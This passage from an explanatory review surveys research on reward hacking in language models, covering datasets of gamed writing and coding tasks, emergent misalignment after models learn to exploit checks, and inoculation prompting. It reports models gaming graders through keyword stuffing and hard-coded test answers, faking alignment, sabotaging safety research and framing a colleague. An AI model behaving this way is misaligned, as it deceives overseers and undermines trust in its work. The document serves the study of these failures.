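Yoon and colleagues' model answered a question about Python code with the word "config" because short answers reliably passed the check. It may have learned only a trick for prompts that limit repeated words, or it may have learned more generally to pass checks regardless of the user's purpose. In the second case, it might also look for loopholes in quite different tasks, or deceive people when deception helps it succeed.

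### Gaming crude measures of writing

Taylor, Chua and colleagues built a dataset called School of Reward Hacks (2025) to study whether learning to game a check changes a model's other behaviour. It has 1,073 tasks of 35 types, of which 973 are in ordinary language and 100 involve code. Each prompt includes the grader's scoring method, which is easy to exploit. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes one example, in which the task is to write a thank-you note and the grader counts phrases like "grateful". The training answers score well on the stated measure but do the task badly.

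Some of these tasks are close to the hard constraints in IFEval. A judge prompt in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) lists ways a model might game them, including keyword stuffing and cutting an answer's substance to meet a length or word-count target. "Practice makes perfect" would count as gaming by that list.

Taylor and colleagues used SFT to make models imitate the gamed answers. The models then gamed unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones and ones where the cheating was more serious. Some but not all of the models also misbehaved in ways unrelated to grading. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on something narrow makes a model deceptive, hostile or harmful in general.

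Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to grading. It gave misaligned answers to some of them. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-32B did too, but less often. Training on a control dataset of very similar tasks with honest answers did not have this effect, so the gaming seems to be responsible, not fine-tuning itself.

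Gaming may spread less readily from code to writing. Khursheed and colleagues used RL to train gpt-oss-20b in coding environments with exploitable checks. On separate coding problems that can be passed only by cheating, the model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. Its rate of gaming rose only slightly on School of Reward Hacks, which includes writing tasks with checks such as phrase counts, though the model already gamed those tasks often. They also trained versions of the model to follow a written constitution with a rule against gaming evaluations. These versions gamed the School of Reward Hacks tasks less, even after the coding RL, but they still learned to cheat on code.

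### Misbehaviour after learning to exploit code

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models in coding environments that came from Anthropic's production training and had exploitable checks. The models learned about the loopholes either from the system prompt or from earlier training on synthetic documents describing them, such as made-up articles and research papers. RL then rewarded the models for using the loopholes.

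Models that learned to exploit the checks also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, fake agreement with their training objectives and sabotage safety research. The coding tasks hadn't rewarded any of this directly.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt Anthropic's experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, because outside researchers couldn't inspect Anthropic's models or environments. They used four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families, programming-contest problems and three loopholes, one of which let a program exit before the tests ran. All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the loopholes, but misalignment beyond the cheating appeared inconsistently.

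In one of the most misaligned runs, an Olmo 7B model averaged 12.8% across six tests of misalignment. In one scenario, the model could frame a colleague for wrongdoing and did so 65% of the time, which accounted for 10.8 of the 12.8 points. GPT-OSS-120B showed little or no increase in misalignment after learning to cheat.

Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in *Shallow Beliefs*, where they trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end, and misalignment rose at about the same point in training as the cheating. Runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no such rise. The shared timing is good evidence that the cheating and the misalignment are connected.

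One attempt to produce emergent misalignment through RL failed. According to an informal online report, a team trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on varied coding environments that contained loopholes, without telling the models about them. Both models learned to cheat frequently, and they also gamed School of Reward Hacks more often. But they showed essentially no wider misalignment, and they often missed loopholes in unfamiliar environments. The team's best guess is that the models had learned a set of tricks without changing in character. A commenter on the report mentioned several earlier failed attempts that researchers had never published. If that is right, the published results make emergent misalignment from RL look more common than it is.

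### Telling the model that gaming is allowed

Anthropic's team reduced the wider misalignment by changing the training prompt's instructions about cheating. In this method, called inoculation prompting, developers permit or request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, then leave that instruction out when they deploy the model.

For the vaccine request, an inoculation prompt might read: "Only the length and the keyword matter here. You don't need to explain anything." With this prompt, "Practice makes perfect" is a reasonable response, and the model can learn to write it without also learning to disregard what a parent wants.

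Jose and Stastny's inoculated models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never did. The five runs without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. One inoculation prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The environment and the reward were the same, so the difference must come from the prompt. This is the best evidence that what a model learns from cheating depends partly on whether it takes the cheating to be permitted.

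Golechha and colleagues didn't find a clear benefit from inoculation prompts. They trained Olmo 7B once with each of six prompt endings, and the highest rates of misalignment in two important scenarios came from runs with inoculation prompts. With only one run per ending, this is weak evidence against the method, but it is a reason not to assume that it works for every model.

In SFT, how much learning to game a check changes other behaviour depends on what the training prompt describes. When Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the School of Reward Hacks examples, GPT-4.1 gave far fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions. It still gamed tasks like those in its training data, but in realistic programming problems it was much less likely to write code that worked only for the listed tests.

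Asking for gaming in the training prompt can reduce the gaming itself. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, trained Qwen2-7B only on code that passed a visible test by hard-coding the answer, with inoculation prompts that asked for such code. With two of the four prompts, the trained model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. It could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the hard-coded examples.

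Inoculation has had mixed results in RL at stopping the gaming itself. According to Tan and colleagues, Azarbal and colleagues found that a variant called recontextualization can reduce gaming. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages gaming, then is trained on them under a prompt that permits it. But in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculation only partially and inconsistently reduced cheating in Qwen3-4B trained on programming problems.

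### Does the model respond to the meaning?

Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation works by making the bad examples less surprising to the model. In the simplified case of a one-token answer, SFT raises the answer's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. This factor is 0.99 when p is 1%, but only 0.10 if an inoculation prompt raises p to 90%. A smaller update should change the model's behaviour less in other contexts.

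Some of the evidence fits this account. When Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, inoculation worked if the prompt mentioned malice or subtle errors. A placebo prompt with similar wording but no mention of errors didn't work. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to inoculate better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

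But none of the prompts tested made Qwen2-7B cheat before training, and inoculation still worked on it, so surprise, as measured, can't explain that result. Small changes in wording also mattered more than their meaning would suggest. To reduce a model's tendency to agree with wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

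A model may also learn to misbehave only when a prompt resembles the one used in training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested inoculated models with prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt. Some of these prompts triggered misalignment even though they were harmless or meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt. The models had looked well behaved on standard questions, so inoculation had partly hidden the problem. The prompts triggered less misalignment when models were trained on their own outputs or on examples with reasoning. Both are common features of RL with verifiable rewards, so inoculation may leave less hidden misalignment there than in ordinary SFT.

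Teaching a model in advance that cheating is acceptable doesn't seem to work as well as saying so in the prompt. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view, defended it when challenged and became more approving of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat through RL, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, worse than the models that had never seen the documents. A model's stated opinion of cheating therefore doesn't reliably predict how learning to cheat will change its other behaviour.

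### Use in production and newer methods

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used inoculation prompting in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. This shows that the company considers the method useful, but not how much it helped.

Developers still need better checks. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents published after August 2026, Anthropic said reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), another developer's technical report, describes training on examples built from past cheating, screening environments for loopholes, auditing them during training and telling the model not to cheat.

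That last instruction is the opposite of inoculation. It makes sense if the checks are sound, but if they aren't, RL will reward the model for disobeying, which could teach it worse behaviour than cheating with permission would. The informal report on Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B tested a version of this by adding severe warnings against cheating partway through training. The models soon went back to cheating but didn't become more broadly misaligned.

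With ordinary inoculation, a user can bring the behaviour back by typing the training prompt or something like it. Africa and Holmes tested this on School of Reward Hacks with three recent open models. Their "inoculated" models used an English prompt and some clean examples, an approach called stratified inoculation. In the table, the gaming score measures how much a model games new tasks without being asked to, from 0 to 100. The misalignment rates are for unrelated questions asked with the inoculation prompt or a close variant included.

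| Model | Gaming, ordinary training | Gaming, inoculated | Misaligned, original model | Misaligned, ordinary training | Misaligned, inoculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78.4 | 16.9 | 12.0% | 30.4% | 14.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.7 | 17.7 | 11.8% | 12.7% | 7.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 44.2 | 31.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |

Inoculation greatly reduced gaming in Qwen and Gemma, but reduced it less in OLMo. The clean examples may explain part of the reduction, since they showed the model how to answer honestly. With the prompt typed in, ordinary training on gamed answers more than doubled the rate of wider misalignment in Qwen but barely changed it in Gemma and OLMo.

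Africa and Holmes's method replaces the English prompt with a newly trained token, which they remove before deployment so that users can't type it. When the English prompt was typed in, the misalignment rate fell to 1.6% for Qwen and 3.4% for Gemma, and gaming stayed about as low as with ordinary inoculation, or lower. The method failed on sycophancy and harassment, and it hides the behaviour without deleting it.

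*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies a related idea at an earlier stage of training. In models later trained on risky advice, the method reduced misalignment from 0.49 to 0.21 on questions similar to that training data, and from 0.41 to 0.17 on others. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the similar questions and about as well on the others.

### How much applies to sound checks

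Most of these experiments were designed to produce cheating. The examples in School of Reward Hacks are deliberately bad, Jose and Stastny's tests were incorrect, and several teams described the loopholes to the model. None of the RL experiments used word limits or keywords as the reward. These experiments therefore can't establish that a working check on word count makes a model deceptive.

Control experiments suggest that training on checkable tasks does little harm by itself. GPT-4.1 didn't become misaligned when it trained on honest answers to tasks similar to those in School of Reward Hacks. Golechha and colleagues repeated their RL with the loopholes closed, still training the models against automatic tests. These models were usually less misaligned than the ones that had learned to cheat, although one Olmo 7B control became slightly more misaligned.

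Real training is likely to mix sound checks with faulty ones, and the damage from the faulty ones can be hard to see. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were when the prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure code examples. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on bad code rather than reinforcement learning on word counts, but it shows that testing a model only on ordinary questions can miss misalignment.

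Instruction-following rewards fall somewhere between the sound and the exploited checks. The verifier correctly measures the length and detects the keyword of the stub "Practice makes perfect", but rewarding the stub also rewards the model for neglecting the request. Unlike some of the coding models, this one isn't breaking an explicit rule against cheating. If such a rule affects what a model learns, rewarding the stub may do less harm.

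Yoon and colleagues' models would be a good test of this. Ordinary IF-RLVR and CALIF used the same prompts and verifiers, but ordinary IF-RLVR produced many more stubs. If the ordinary IF-RLVR models also gamed the writing tasks in School of Reward Hacks more often than the CALIF models, or deceived people more often in unrelated scenarios, that would suggest that learning to write stubs had changed more than how they satisfy word limits.
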